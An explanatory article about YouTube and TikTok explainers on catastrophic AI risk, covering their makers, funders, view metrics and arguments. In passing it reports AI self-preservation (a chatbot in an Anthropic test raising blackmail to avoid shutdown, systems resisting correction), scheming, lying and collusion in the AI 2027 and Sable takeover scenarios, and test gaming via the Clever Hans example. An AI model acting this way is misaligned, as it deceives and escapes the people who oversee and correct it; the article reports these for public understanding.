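# Online video explainers on AI risk: who makes them, who pays, who watches and what they change

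## What AI-risk explainers are and how they developed

AI-risk explainers are online videos that teach people without technical training why advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most are on YouTube, with shorter ones on TikTok and Instagram. The genre grew out of filmed lectures and interviews in the 2010s, and for years a handful of people made nearly all of the videos. By 2026 charities were paying established science presenters to cover the subject, and some videos were passing a million views. It is much harder to find out how many of those views came from people who did not already accept the argument.

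### The argument

Most of the videos share a core argument that AI may become more capable than people, may pursue goals that nobody intended, and may resist correction. Rob Miles, who has made such videos for longer than almost anyone, explains it in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). An AI system that behaves like an agent chooses its actions to achieve some goal. Its makers try to give it the goal they intend, but they may fail. (The field calls getting this right "alignment".) With a weak system, failure hardly matters, because someone notices the odd behaviour, switches the machine off and tries again. Miles's example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go far better than any person but can act only within the game. A general system acts in the same world as its engineers, so it could interfere with the off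 switch or with their plan to retrain it.

None of this requires an AI to be malicious or conscious, but it does require that developers can fail to give it the goal they intended. They can't simply write down the right goal, because engineers train modern AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. A company can write rules and train a model on them, but it has no reliable way to look inside the model afterwards and check that it learned to follow them.

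Early explainers relied on thought experiments, such as a stamp-collecting machine that turns everything within reach into stamps. Newer ones can use laboratory results. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, describes a hit video based on a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. Results like that make resistance to correction look less hypothetical, though an experiment on one chatbot doesn't show how a far stronger system would behave.

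The videos also cover other dangers. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator, which funds creators, asks for work on control problems, misaligned goals and the concentration of power in large technology companies. Some videos deal with misuse, such as an amateur using a model to help build a biological weapon. Many creators introduce the subject through job losses, although these are not AI risk in the catastrophic sense.

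Experts disagree about how likely catastrophe is. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, without citing a survey, that most see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, and think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the messiness of the real world. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected similar warnings from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That week Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) countered in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such predictions generate press and impress investors, and that the companies themselves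 are the greater threat.

People in this quarrel are partly arguing about different claims. Someone can believe that today's systems pose no imminent danger to humanity and still see a one-in-ten chance that AI will endanger it over the coming decades. A viewer who hears only that "experts are worried", or that they aren't, can't tell which claim the experts had in mind.

### What YouTube counts

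Nearly every claim about the reach of these videos relies on YouTube's own metrics. YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a video's thumbnail, the small picture that advertises it, has been on screen for more than a second. Click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Half of all channels and videos have a rate between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*.

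A high click-through rate often means a small and loyal audience. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives the example of a new video that gets 10,000 impressions, mostly among fans, and clicks on 9% of them. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and the rate has fallen to 3.5%, but clicks have risen from 900 to 3,500. The rate among the 90,000 later impressions is about 2.9%, roughly a third of the rate among the first 10,000. A falling click-through rate can therefore be a good sign for a video meant to reach strangers.

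YouTube used to count a view of a long video only after someone had played it for a minimum number of seconds, which it never published. The often-quoted thirty seconds comes from the rules for advertisements, as PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views* points out. For Shorts, its clips of up to three minutes, YouTube dropped any minimum on March 31, 2025, and it counts replays too. Since August 24, 2026, the Shorts rule has covered every format. YouTube (2026) now counts a view from the first frame, even if the video started only because someone's cursor was hovering over the thumbnail. The stricter measure is now called an "engaged view". YouTube did not recalculate old totals, so a million views on a long video from 2025 and a million on one from autumn 2026 are not equivalent.

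Watch time is the total time people spend watching a video. Dividing it by the number of views gives the average view duration, and dividing that by the video's length gives the average percentage viewed. Subscribers are accounts that have chosen to follow a channel. Their number is a fair guide to the channel's regular audience but a poor guide to who saw a particular video.

A small invented example shows how little "a million views" settles. The sum is

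viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × average percentage viewed.

If a 40-minute documentary gets a million views and the average viewer watches 45% of it, the total is 18 million viewer-minutes. That is 54 times the total for a 30-second Short with a million views whose average viewer watches two thirds of it, which is about 333,000 viewer-minutes. If 600,000 of the documentary's views were thumbnail previews that stopped after a second, and the 45% average applied only to the rest, its total would drop to about 7.2 million viewer-minutes, but the public counter would still show a million views.

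The number of views is also different from the number of viewers. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (Messinger, 2025), a list of who is working in the field, reproduces a comment about a French video with nearly five million views, which the commenter took to be plausibly more than 10% of French adults. France has over 50 million adults, so the share would be slightly under 10% even if every view came from a different French adult. Some people also watch more than once, and some viewers are outside France.

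### From filmed lectures to recruited presenters

In the 2010s, AI risk reached video mostly through talks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, gave a TED talk on the subject in 2015. Computerphile, a computer science channel, filmed interviews with Miles, who started his own channel in 2017, one of the first devoted to AI risk. The animation channel Rational Animations followed. By 2021, some of Miles's technical videos had close to a million views, a larger audience than the subject's reputation suggested.

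ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave explainers a new starting point, an AI system that viewers could try themselves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Video presenters with no standing in the field could now point to the concern of people building the technology. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so it supports the claim that the risk is serious but little else.

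Well-funded productions began in 2025. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact, launched a channel called AI in Context with two full-time staff and hired camera and sound crews. Other organisations began to sponsor videos on channels that already had large audiences, and in 2026 they began recruiting creators. The Frame Fellowship, for example, brought 11 creators to San Francisco between January and March, as its co-founder recounts in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. A second group of 14 followed in August.

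This reflects a change of mind about whom to persuade. For about a decade, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on getting elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously, and the people trained with this money found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Video was a low-status sideline. Miles explained this in 2021 by saying that people who learn an idea from a video tend to credit a book they never read, so everyone overrates books and underrates YouTube, and people who work on YouTube have to accept a loss of prestige. His explanation still seems right to media-minded people in the field.

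The two audiences may call for different tones. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a split between incrementalists, who think a moderate message preserves access to government, academia and industry, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, which is betting that the public is tired of careful phrasing and would respond to a blunt case. The review notes that each camp sincerely believes its message and also thinks it is the better publicity. By 2026 discontent with AI companies had spread across both American parties, which gave the public strategy more support to draw on. The public strategy also has drawbacks. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push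 back against it.

### Two works that many videos adapt

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story with specific dates about how AI might overtake people. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, wrote it with three other forecasters and the blogger Scott Alexander, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and each model helps to build the next. By September 2027 its Agent-4 does research better than any human, has goals its makers never intended, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In October a leaked memo leads to government oversight, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues because it fears a Chinese rival two months behind. The American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal and merge into a joint successor,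 which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to reassess, researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shut it down, and a small group of executives and officials ends up in charge of its safer replacements. At publication the team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, a distinction that a video title can easily omit. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Their biggest error was about public salience, because the survey they had chosen to track how much AI is on people's minds had shown no progress.

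*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) came out five months later and gives no timetable. Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead MIRI, start with how companies make AI. They explain that an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts trillions of numbers until the outputs are useful, and that nobody understands what goes on inside the result. India's World's review treats this as the book's central claim. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop their own goals, that these goals will bring them into conflict with humanity, and that humanity would lose easily. They tell one possible extinction story, set out what survival would take and call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. The book became a New York Times bestseller. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum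 by someone sympathetic to the cause, calls the argument vague and completely abstract. The reviewer had hoped for a detailed account of how present systems work and why current safety methods would fail.

The AI 2027 scenario gives a film-maker characters, dates and a villain. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (Messinger and Floyd), the channel's founders explain that they started with it because a story can hold viewers who have no reason yet to trust the presenter, whereas a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on trust.

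### Who makes the videos

Makers fall into roughly five kinds, and to judge their reach it helps to know why each kind's viewers came. People who follow a specialist channel, such as Miles's or AI in Context, have mostly chosen the subject. Subscribers to a general science channel came for physics or biology and get AI risk as one episode among many. Veritasium, whose hosts AI safety groups have approached, has more than 20 million subscribers. Podcasters offer conversations of an hour or more, often to listeners who are loyal to the host and not especially to the topic.

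Short-video creators make clips of about a minute and can reach audiences that the rest of the field barely reaches. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT and mostly discusses AI in relation to jobs, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women and that many of her viewers are in East Africa and the African diaspora.

Campaign groups usually want viewers to support a law or a halt. The categories overlap, since a charity can run a specialist channel and a campaign group can pay a science channel for an episode. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and the first months of 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.

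## Channels devoted to AI risk

Campaign groups have struggled to find viewers on their own channels, but a specialist channel can attract a large audience. AI in Context had no audience of its own when it published its first video in July 2025, and by March 2026 that video had passed 10 million views. Most channels devoted to AI risk are much smaller, and some publish only a few videos a year. Their best chance of reaching people who weren't already interested is a video that spreads well beyond their regular viewers, or a guest appearance on another channel.

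### Rob Miles

Miles, who has a background in computer science, kept appearing on Computerphile after starting his own channel. In early 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he warned in a Computerphile video about AI companies racing each other. Lethal Intelligence's *Curb your AI safety* included a clip of this warning in 2025, with the comment that his worst fears seemed to have come true.

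On his own channel, Miles usually talks to the camera alone and explains one concept or piece of research. According to the channel's description, as reproduced on the website Upcarta, the videos cover AI safety research "for everyone" and leave out science fiction. Miles thinks science communicators overestimate how much they need to simplify, and that there is real demand for detail. His videos include *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety*, from about 2020, which answers common objections, and an 18-minute introduction to the field from about 2021.

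Miles rarely releases new videos. He told Clearer Thinking in 2021 that he ran the channel "pretty poorly", because he wants each video to be the best available on its subject. He sees no point in making a video if he would send a curious friend to someone else's, and he often gets part of the way through a project and throws it out. YouTube favors regular uploads, so he probably loses viewers this way. He can work like this because donors support him and he treats YouTube as free hosting. In July 2025, *Robert Miles AI Safety*, a copy of YouTube's listings, showed a 24-minute video of career advice from that spring next to videos four and five years old.

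His audience is larger than the channel suggests. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, September 2025) estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching it, assuming that the average viewer watches a third of each video. Miles replied with the total from his own records, 46.4 million minutes, which implies that his viewers watch nearly half of each video, if both figures cover the same videos. He also adapted the paper's method to his AI videos on Computerphile and got another 97 million minutes. By that estimate, about two thirds of the time people have spent watching Miles explain AI was on Computerphile. Viewers came to that channel for computer science in general, so his guest appearances are more likely to have reached new people than anything on his own channel, though Computerphile's audience is hardly a cross-section of the public.

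Miles is the best-known AI safety YouTuber within the field. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, in varying words, which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and all of them named Miles first. A few said they worked in AI safety at least partly because of him. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos on the same subject, replied that Miles was the earliest and is one of the few who show their face. Both explanations could be true. People who can name a favourite AI safety YouTuber already follow the subject, so the answers measure his standing among them but are little evidence of his standing with the wider public.

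Miles worried early on that people enjoyed his videos, talked about them at dinner and then just went on with their lives. In 2021 he set up a server on Discord, a chat platform, initially for about a hundred of his paying supporters. A bot called Stampy, named after the stamp-collecting machine in one of his Computerphile videos, searched the comments under his videos for questions and posted them on the server. Members discussed each question and drafted a reply, which Stampy posted on YouTube once enough members had approved it with a "stamp".

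A stamp counted for more if it came from a member with a high score, and a member's score depended on the stamps that others had given to that member's replies. Because each score depended on the others, the software solved for them together as a system of linear equations, much as Google's original PageRank algorithm rated web pages by the ratings of the pages that linked to them. Miles fixed his own score at one, which anchored the scores to his idea of a good answer.

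The project grew into AISafety.info, a website of short written answers to questions about AI risk, with a chatbot for questions they don't cover. Viewers can look up their particular objections on the site, which they can't do with a video. Someone who thinks that engineers could just unplug a dangerous machine, for example, can go straight to that point. But people have to arrive with a question, so the site is more useful to a viewer whose interest a video has already caught than to someone who has never thought about the subject.

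### Rational Animations

Someone who publishes only as "Writer" started Rational Animations with their girlfriend in February 2021. *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) describes a plan to hold fundraisers and to bring the ideas of rationality (methods for reasoning well) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time) to a broader audience. The channel wasn't mainly about AI at that point.

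By April 2025 the channel had 351,000 subscribers and a remote team of about 40 artists, writers and technical people, according to the self-description in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). The description named AI safety and alignment as the team's particular focus. Writer still runs the channel and writes most of its scripts. The team also sells its services, and *Rational Animations offers animation production and writing* advertises work ranging from storyboards to turning research into a screenplay.

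Writer's posts from 2025 show how far the subject had shifted toward AI. A February video was about knowledge that can be dangerous to spread. The next, made with ControlAI, was about what happens if AI keeps getting smarter, and another was about when AI might automate all mental work. Two more videos on AI followed in July. One described step by step how an AI that takes on a harmful persona could bring about human extinction. The other was a fairly technical cartoon about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. It also explained sandwiching, an experiment for studying that problem. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. They ask the ordinary people to get good work out of the model without expert help, and then have experts check how well they did.

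The team's best-known videos tell stories, many of them adapted from essays and fables already popular among people worried about AI. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, for example, humanity discovers that its universe is a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than people do. Generations of scientists study each scrap of information from outside, work out how the beings' world functions, and eventually gain power over its inhabitants before they understand what is happening. The audience identifies with the humans, who are in the position of the AI. A viewer who has approved of the humans' plan may find it harder to believe that a few engineers could contain a much faster mind.

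Another approach is to begin with a historical oddity. *What a 100-year-old horse teaches us about AI* is about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was reading the questioner's body language. The video uses him to explain how an AI model can pass a test by picking up cues, without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. It had 456,000 views on August 17, 2026, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. *Do they know that we know that they know?*, a puzzle about shared knowledge, had 659,000 views.

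On that date the channel had 470,000 subscribers, a third more than in April 2025, and 34.2 million total views. Its most popular video by far, with 5.5 million views (16% of the total), shows Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, so not all of the channel's views are evidence of interest in AI. The YouTube account dates from 2011, ten years before Writer announced the project, so the Game of Life video may be older than Rational Animations.

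Animation is slow, and OutlierKit put the recent rate at about one long video every three months, averaging just under 12 minutes. The number of uploads still rose from 46 to 118 between April 2025 and August 2026, but most of the additions are probably Shorts.

### AI in Context

AI in Context has made the fewest videos of the three and has drawn by far the most views per video. 80,000 Hours produces it through a video programme run by Chana Messinger. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the videos and is their main scriptwriter. Phoebe Brooks, who came from the film industry, directs and edits. The team had planned narrated videos with graphics, closer to the explainers of the news site Vox, and arrived at the look of a cinema documentary partly by accident.

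Messinger and Floyd wanted the first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, to convey that superintelligence is plausible, that it may come soon, that it may largely determine how the coming decades go, and that things aren't on track to go well. The video retells the AI 2027 scenario. Floyd narrates the events, and the video includes expert opinion on how seriously to take them.

The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the video had 8.9 million by late December 2025. People had watched it for about 1.4 million hours, or roughly nine and a half minutes per view, and it had brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers. The topic probably explains much of this. Drew Spartz's video on the same scenario got several million views, and the physics presenter Mithuna Yoganathan's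 got about eight times her usual number. But neither reached 10 million, so the team's storytelling and production presumably helped too.

The second video, released about three months later, was meant to test whether the first had been a fluke. *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* recounts how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to post Nazi abuse and call itself "MechaHitler" in the summer of 2025. The video traces the behaviour to a change in the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before any user types anything. It then covers xAI's safety record, the race between companies and Musk's path from leading advocate of caution to owner of an AI company. It had 2.7 million views by late December 2025 and passed 3 million by March 2026. Some commenters complained that it was too soft on Musk and others that it was too hard on him,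 which Messinger took as a sign of balance.

Neither the AI 2027 video nor the MechaHitler video set out the full case for worrying about AI. Matt Reardon's main objection to the AI 2027 video was that it didn't make an argument, though he thought the MechaHitler video did better. The team had come to a similar view. Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that they had been approaching their central message indirectly and wanted to present one complete argument for extinction risk at least once. They chose the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and published the video on March 10, 2026.

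The video adapts the book's central fictional story, in which an AI called Sable takes over, and alternates between the story and the reasoning behind it. Floyd interviewed Nate Soares for five hours because the team wanted his whole way of thinking, not just a summary of the book. The other interviewees, whose opinions of the book vary, were Bill Foster, a member of Congress, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The team also says where it disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, so the video is less of an advertisement for the book than its title suggests.

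The reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum was warm, but one viewer thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one. Another couldn't tell why Sable did what it did, or why the virus it released stopped where it did. These viewers know the subject better than most people, so if they got lost, newcomers probably did too, although a couple of comments are weak evidence about an audience of a million.

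In April 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026) mentioned that the channel had won a public vote for a Webby, an internet award, in documentary storytelling. In a second job advertisement in May, 80,000 Hours sought someone to take over production logistics and reported that the channel had published three videos, each with more than a million views. Brooks had joined full time by then. As far as the published figures show, each video has been less popular than the one before, though the third had been out for only two months. The gap between videos has also grown, from about three months to about five. In January, Messinger had said that averaging more than three months per video seemed bad to her, because AI might advance too quickly for a slower schedule.

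### Smaller channels and podcasts

Drew Spartz's channel, Species, publishes more often and in a darker tone. A listing from August 2025, *Species*, shows 73,400 subscribers and 15 videos, including *You Have No Idea How Terrified AI Scientists Actually Are* and a 38-minute film of the AI 2027 scenario. That film had several million views, so the great majority of its viewers did not subscribe. According to socialdiscovery.app's *Species*, Spartz published a video about every 28 days in the year to May 2026, averaging 18 minutes each. He mainly covers worst cases, such as the May video's scenario of the first 48 hours of a civil war between AIs.

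Siliconversations makes humorous cartoons with very simple drawings. It needs a much smaller team than Rational Animations and has had support from the Future of Life Institute. John Leaver runs three channels, Digital Engine, Pindex and Inside AI. Shaïman Thürler's Le Futurologue and Gaëtan Selle's The Flares cover similar topics in French. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has started a video programme under Petr Lebedev, a former producer and scriptwriter for Veritasium.

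Several other makers mainly publish conversations. On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira argues with guests about how likely AI is to destroy humanity. He often begins by asking for their "P(doom)", the probability they would put on it. The AI Risk Network grew out of *For Humanity*, a podcast by the former television journalist John Sherman, who talks to people with no technical background about the threat to their families. Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution covers AI in general, and much of it concerns what the systems can do. Labenz has said that he gets more engagement from audio listeners than from YouTube.

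The Future of Life Institute's podcast is still active. Its September 29, 2026 episode, *Visualizing Moloch*, is about a short film on the AI race. Abramovitch and Austin credited the podcast with 17 million views, but Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole channel. Three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war accounted for about 12 million of those views, and he counted roughly one million for the podcast episodes.

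Trazzi has tried most formats. He began with long interviews on his channel The Inside View, then made a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In June 2025 he started posting clips on TikTok about once a day. One of his two most-watched YouTube videos is an interview with Miles.

### What each format does well

A single presenter such as Miles can explain an idea precisely without a crew. He can spend 20 minutes defining one idea, raising the obvious objection and answering it. The format depends on viewers who already want to understand the idea or who trust the presenter.

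Animated fiction requires less trust from viewers, and it dates slowly. A story about a horse or an alien message makes the same point whatever the latest model can do, which matters to a team that needs months for each video. But a fable can't support the claim it illustrates. *That Alien Message* makes it easy to imagine a fast mind outwitting a slow one, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a mind, or that it would be hostile. Live-action fiction has the same limitation, though Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* partly overcomes it. Its characters are television writers who try to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their series and argue about whether the plot makes sense.

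Documentary storytelling has reached the most people. AI in Context's three videos suggest a trade-off, since the one with the least argument had the most views, while some viewers found the one with the most argument confusing. This comparison is a weak guide for planning videos, because the topics differed and the first video had the advantage of novelty.

Debates are the only format here in which someone who rejects the argument can reply at length. That should make Doom Debates useful to sceptics, who can hear their objections from someone who shares them. But few people watch an hour or more of argument about a question that doesn't yet interest them, so the viewers who would benefit most are probably the hardest to attract.

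Long interviews lose most of their audience early. Trazzi found that viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his and about 12% of his most popular podcasts. But 12% of a two-hour interview is more than 14 minutes, about three times as long as the average viewer spent on the short video. Those viewers hear the beginning of the conversation, though, and guests often get to their main point later.

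Makers disagree most about clips. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikToks a very low score for quality, arguing that they were mostly excerpts from other people's podcasts and that this is a poor way to get a message across. Trazzi thought the score was far too low. A sensible middle position is that clips are good for making people aware of the subject, but worse for persuading them to act or informing those who already work on it. A one-minute clip can show that a famous scientist is frightened, but it rarely has time to explain why.

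### What the makers want viewers to do

All these makers think that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. They differ over what a worried viewer should do next.

Miles's 2025 video gives advice on careers in AI safety, and 80,000 Hours' page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, updated in September 2026, links to guides on technical research, government policy, computer security and AI hardware, among other paths. Only a small share of an audience of millions could act on this advice. On 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* page, Floyd makes a much broader appeal, telling visitors that AI is "now everyone's problem" and offering to catch them up. Messinger has admitted that the team wants viewers to do something with what they learn but isn't sure what. For the March 2026 video, the team built a web page that sorts people by whether they need more background, more skills or a list of opportunities.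 One commenter asked for suggestions for people who won't be changing jobs, such as where to donate.

Others want governments to stop the technology. Shapira and Sherman both argue for halting the race to superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. ControlAI also runs a political campaign for a ban, and Rational Animations, a channel with a broad educational mission, made a video with the group.

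This reflects a disagreement about whether safety research can succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares spent many years on such research, concluded that it would achieve too little too late, and turned to persuading the public. People who agree with them will think a video that sends talented viewers into research labs has the wrong goal, while people who think the research is going reasonably well may see a total ban as unnecessary. The two requests can be combined, since someone could spend a career in AI policy working for a ban, but they suit different audiences. A few hundred capable recruits would be a great success for a careers charity, whereas a campaign for a ban needs millions of voters, most of whom will never watch a specialist channel.

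## General science channels that take up AI risk

People who would never subscribe to a channel about AI risk may still come across the subject on a general science channel. Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio, had 25.8 million subscribers to its English channel in 2026, about 55 times as many as Rational Animations. Kurzgesagt's subscribers signed up for short films on medicine, physics and ant wars. What they learn about AI risk depends on which video they watch, because the studio's AI videos have covered several quite different worries.

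### How Kurzgesagt makes a video

Philipp Dettmer founded Kurzgesagt in Munich in 2013, and its first video explained evolution. In a 2017 video, the studio put its full-time staff at 12. By October 2025 it had almost 70, plus many freelancers. It also runs channels in German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. *Let's create together!*, its page for possible sponsors, advertises an audience of more than 25 million people in nine languages. The English channel alone now has that many subscribers, so the figure is probably old.

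In 2026 Kurzgesagt's English channel had more than 350 videos, including Shorts, and 4.04 billion views, an average of about 11.5 million per video. A typical video gets fewer, because a few hits raise the average (one on the coronavirus, from March 2020, has over 89 million). AI in Context's first video got just over 10 million views, which is exceptional for a specialist channel but close to Kurzgesagt's average.

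Kurzgesagt's scripts start with books and research papers. The studio's *Our video process* describes about a dozen drafts, advice from experts, and a published list of sources for each video. In a video about its own trustworthiness, transcribed by VoiceTube, the studio says that experts often find a flaw or point to contradictory research, and that "many scripts die" at this stage. A script about loneliness took more than a year and a half.

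According to Kurzgesagt's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, two or three people check each script in depth and one to three outside experts criticise it. Checking facts and compiling sources takes around 100 hours. *How to Make a Kurzgesagt Video (in Just 1200 Hours)* gives an older estimate of 1,200 hours for a whole video, so these tasks may take about a twelfth of the total. A checker's task can be narrower than judging the whole argument. Kreuzer, in *scicomm club*, describes working for the studio as a fact-checker and receiving a script with specific instructions, such as to check the translations on two pages.

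The studio still makes mistakes. In 2019 it removed two 2015 videos, on addiction and the European refugee crisis, because they fell short of its later standards. When viewers complained that a July 2024 video on exercise was too simple, it consulted more experts and released a new version in September. It also simplifies its subjects on purpose. Kurzgesagt's *Behind the Lies*, which introduces a video on this practice, cheerfully admits that the studio is "lying in each and every video".

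This process suits subjects like the immune system, where most of the facts a ten-minute film needs are settled in the literature. It helps less with forecasts, because a checker can confirm that a researcher predicted superintelligence but not that the prediction will come true.

### From job losses to the last invention

Kurzgesagt's first big AI video, in 2017, was about work. *Information Age automation is coming for your job* summarises the video as arguing that machines used to raise productivity and create new and better jobs, but that automation in the information age will move faster than new kinds of jobs can appear. The video's two main sources were popular books on automation, one of them Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*. The video compares two film-rental companies. Blockbuster had 84,000 employees and $6 billion in revenue in 2004, or about $71,000 per employee. Netflix had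 4,500 employees and $9 billion in revenue in 2016, or $2 million per employee. The studio offered itself as another example, since a television station would need far more than its 12 people to reach the same audience.

The extinction argument came seven years later, in Kurzgesagt's *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?*, a video of nearly 17 minutes released on August 6, 2024. It starts with flatworms and explains that intelligence uses energy, so most animals evolved only as much as they needed for a narrow range of tasks. Human intelligence became general, and people took over the planet. The video then traces the same path for AI, from single-purpose programs in the 1960s to a 1997 chess computer, which it compares to a bee, and on to networks that learn by themselves and that nobody fully understands. ChatGPT is much broader than its predecessors, but the video still classes it as narrow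 and says it doesn't understand what it writes. The next step would be artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could learn any mental task a person can.

The video's best argument at this point is that an AGI is software, so its owner could run a million copies at once, each thinking ten times faster than a person and never stopping. The video compares this with the world's 8 million scientists but doesn't do the calculation. Each copy would work 168 hours a week at ten times human speed, while a person normally works about 40. Even if no copy were cleverer than an ordinary researcher, a million of them would do the work of roughly 42 million scientists, five times as many as exist.

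The video then describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI that can do AI research builds better and better AI. The result might be a being to which people seem as stupid as squirrels seem to us. This superintelligence could bring "unimaginable wealth and happiness", or it could end humanity, with nobody able to stop it. The video also briefly mentions misuse, including a virus engineered to kill only people with green eyes, and the possibility that whoever controls AGI ends up owning the economy.

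The video hardly explains why the second ending might happen. It says that nobody knows what a superintelligence would want and that humans have not been kind to less intelligent animals. The video makes a good case that superintelligence would be powerful, but offers only an analogy for why it would be dangerous. It leaves out the alignment problem, the central step in Rob Miles's version of the argument, so it gives newcomers no answer to the thought that we could just build a nice one.

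### What the reviewers changed

Miles was one of the three experts who gave feedback on the script, according to Kurzgesagt's source sheet. The others were Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later led the AI 2027 project, and Jonathan Richard Schwarz, an AI researcher at Harvard. Two of the three are among the best-known people warning about AI, and the sheet lists no prominent sceptic. Kurzgesagt also discloses there that Open Philanthropy, a sponsor of the studio, funds several of the organisations cited, and says that the sponsor had no influence on the content.

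The changes that can be traced made the script less alarming, though one might expect such a panel to do the opposite. The lines on the source sheet seem to come from an earlier draft, and some differ from the narration that VoiceTube transcribed. The sheet says of human-level AGI, "The scary thing is this could happen suddenly", and then that most AI researchers expect "this" to happen during the century. The narration drops the first sentence. This was an improvement, because the draft made it sound as if most researchers expected a sudden jump. The draft also says that some researchers fear a runaway process "may be inevitable". In the narration, some experts fear it could be very fast if AI learns to improve itself directly, and the narrator adds, "This is all speculative." The published documents don't show who asked for these changes.

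The claim about researchers holds up reasonably well. Its main source is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, conducted before ChatGPT, in which 289 machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform typical workers at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks by 2060. The other half of the sentence, "maybe already in a few years", is less well supported. The sheet cites an economic model with an average estimate of 2041 and an earliest date of 2028. It also cites the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, who thinks AGI is impossible in principle. The video never mentions that anyone holds this view, and very few viewers open a source sheet.

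The ending has an odd tone. The narrator says that nobody knows how long humanity has before it must confront its AI future, then goes straight into an advertisement for online lessons from the sponsor, Brilliant, with the line "Luckily, you still have plenty of time to prepare for it". The description under the video offers anyone scared of an AI takeover a "Survival Kit for the Future" from the studio's shop. Jokes like these are part of why people enjoy the channel, but they probably also lead some viewers to think that nobody involved is very worried.

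### AI slop is a different problem

The narrator promised more videos about these possible futures. But Kurzgesagt's October 7, 2025 video was about cheap AI-made content, or "slop", and the threat it posed to the internet and to the studio.

The video centres on a research project about brown dwarfs, objects too small to become stars. The studio says it condensed several months of experience into this one invented example. AI research tools produced dozens of pages of notes with sources. More than 80% of the claims checked out, but nobody could trace the rest, and outside experts independently flagged the same claims as suspicious. One source that seemed solid was a news article that looked AI-written. A few weeks later, another channel published a popular video containing the invented facts, which the next AI system to research brown dwarfs could find and treat as a source.

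Plenty of evidence supported the studio's worry. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that automated almost everything, including scripts, narration and thumbnails. Some of its channels had more than a million subscribers. On one channel, the operators left stray chatbot text in the video descriptions.

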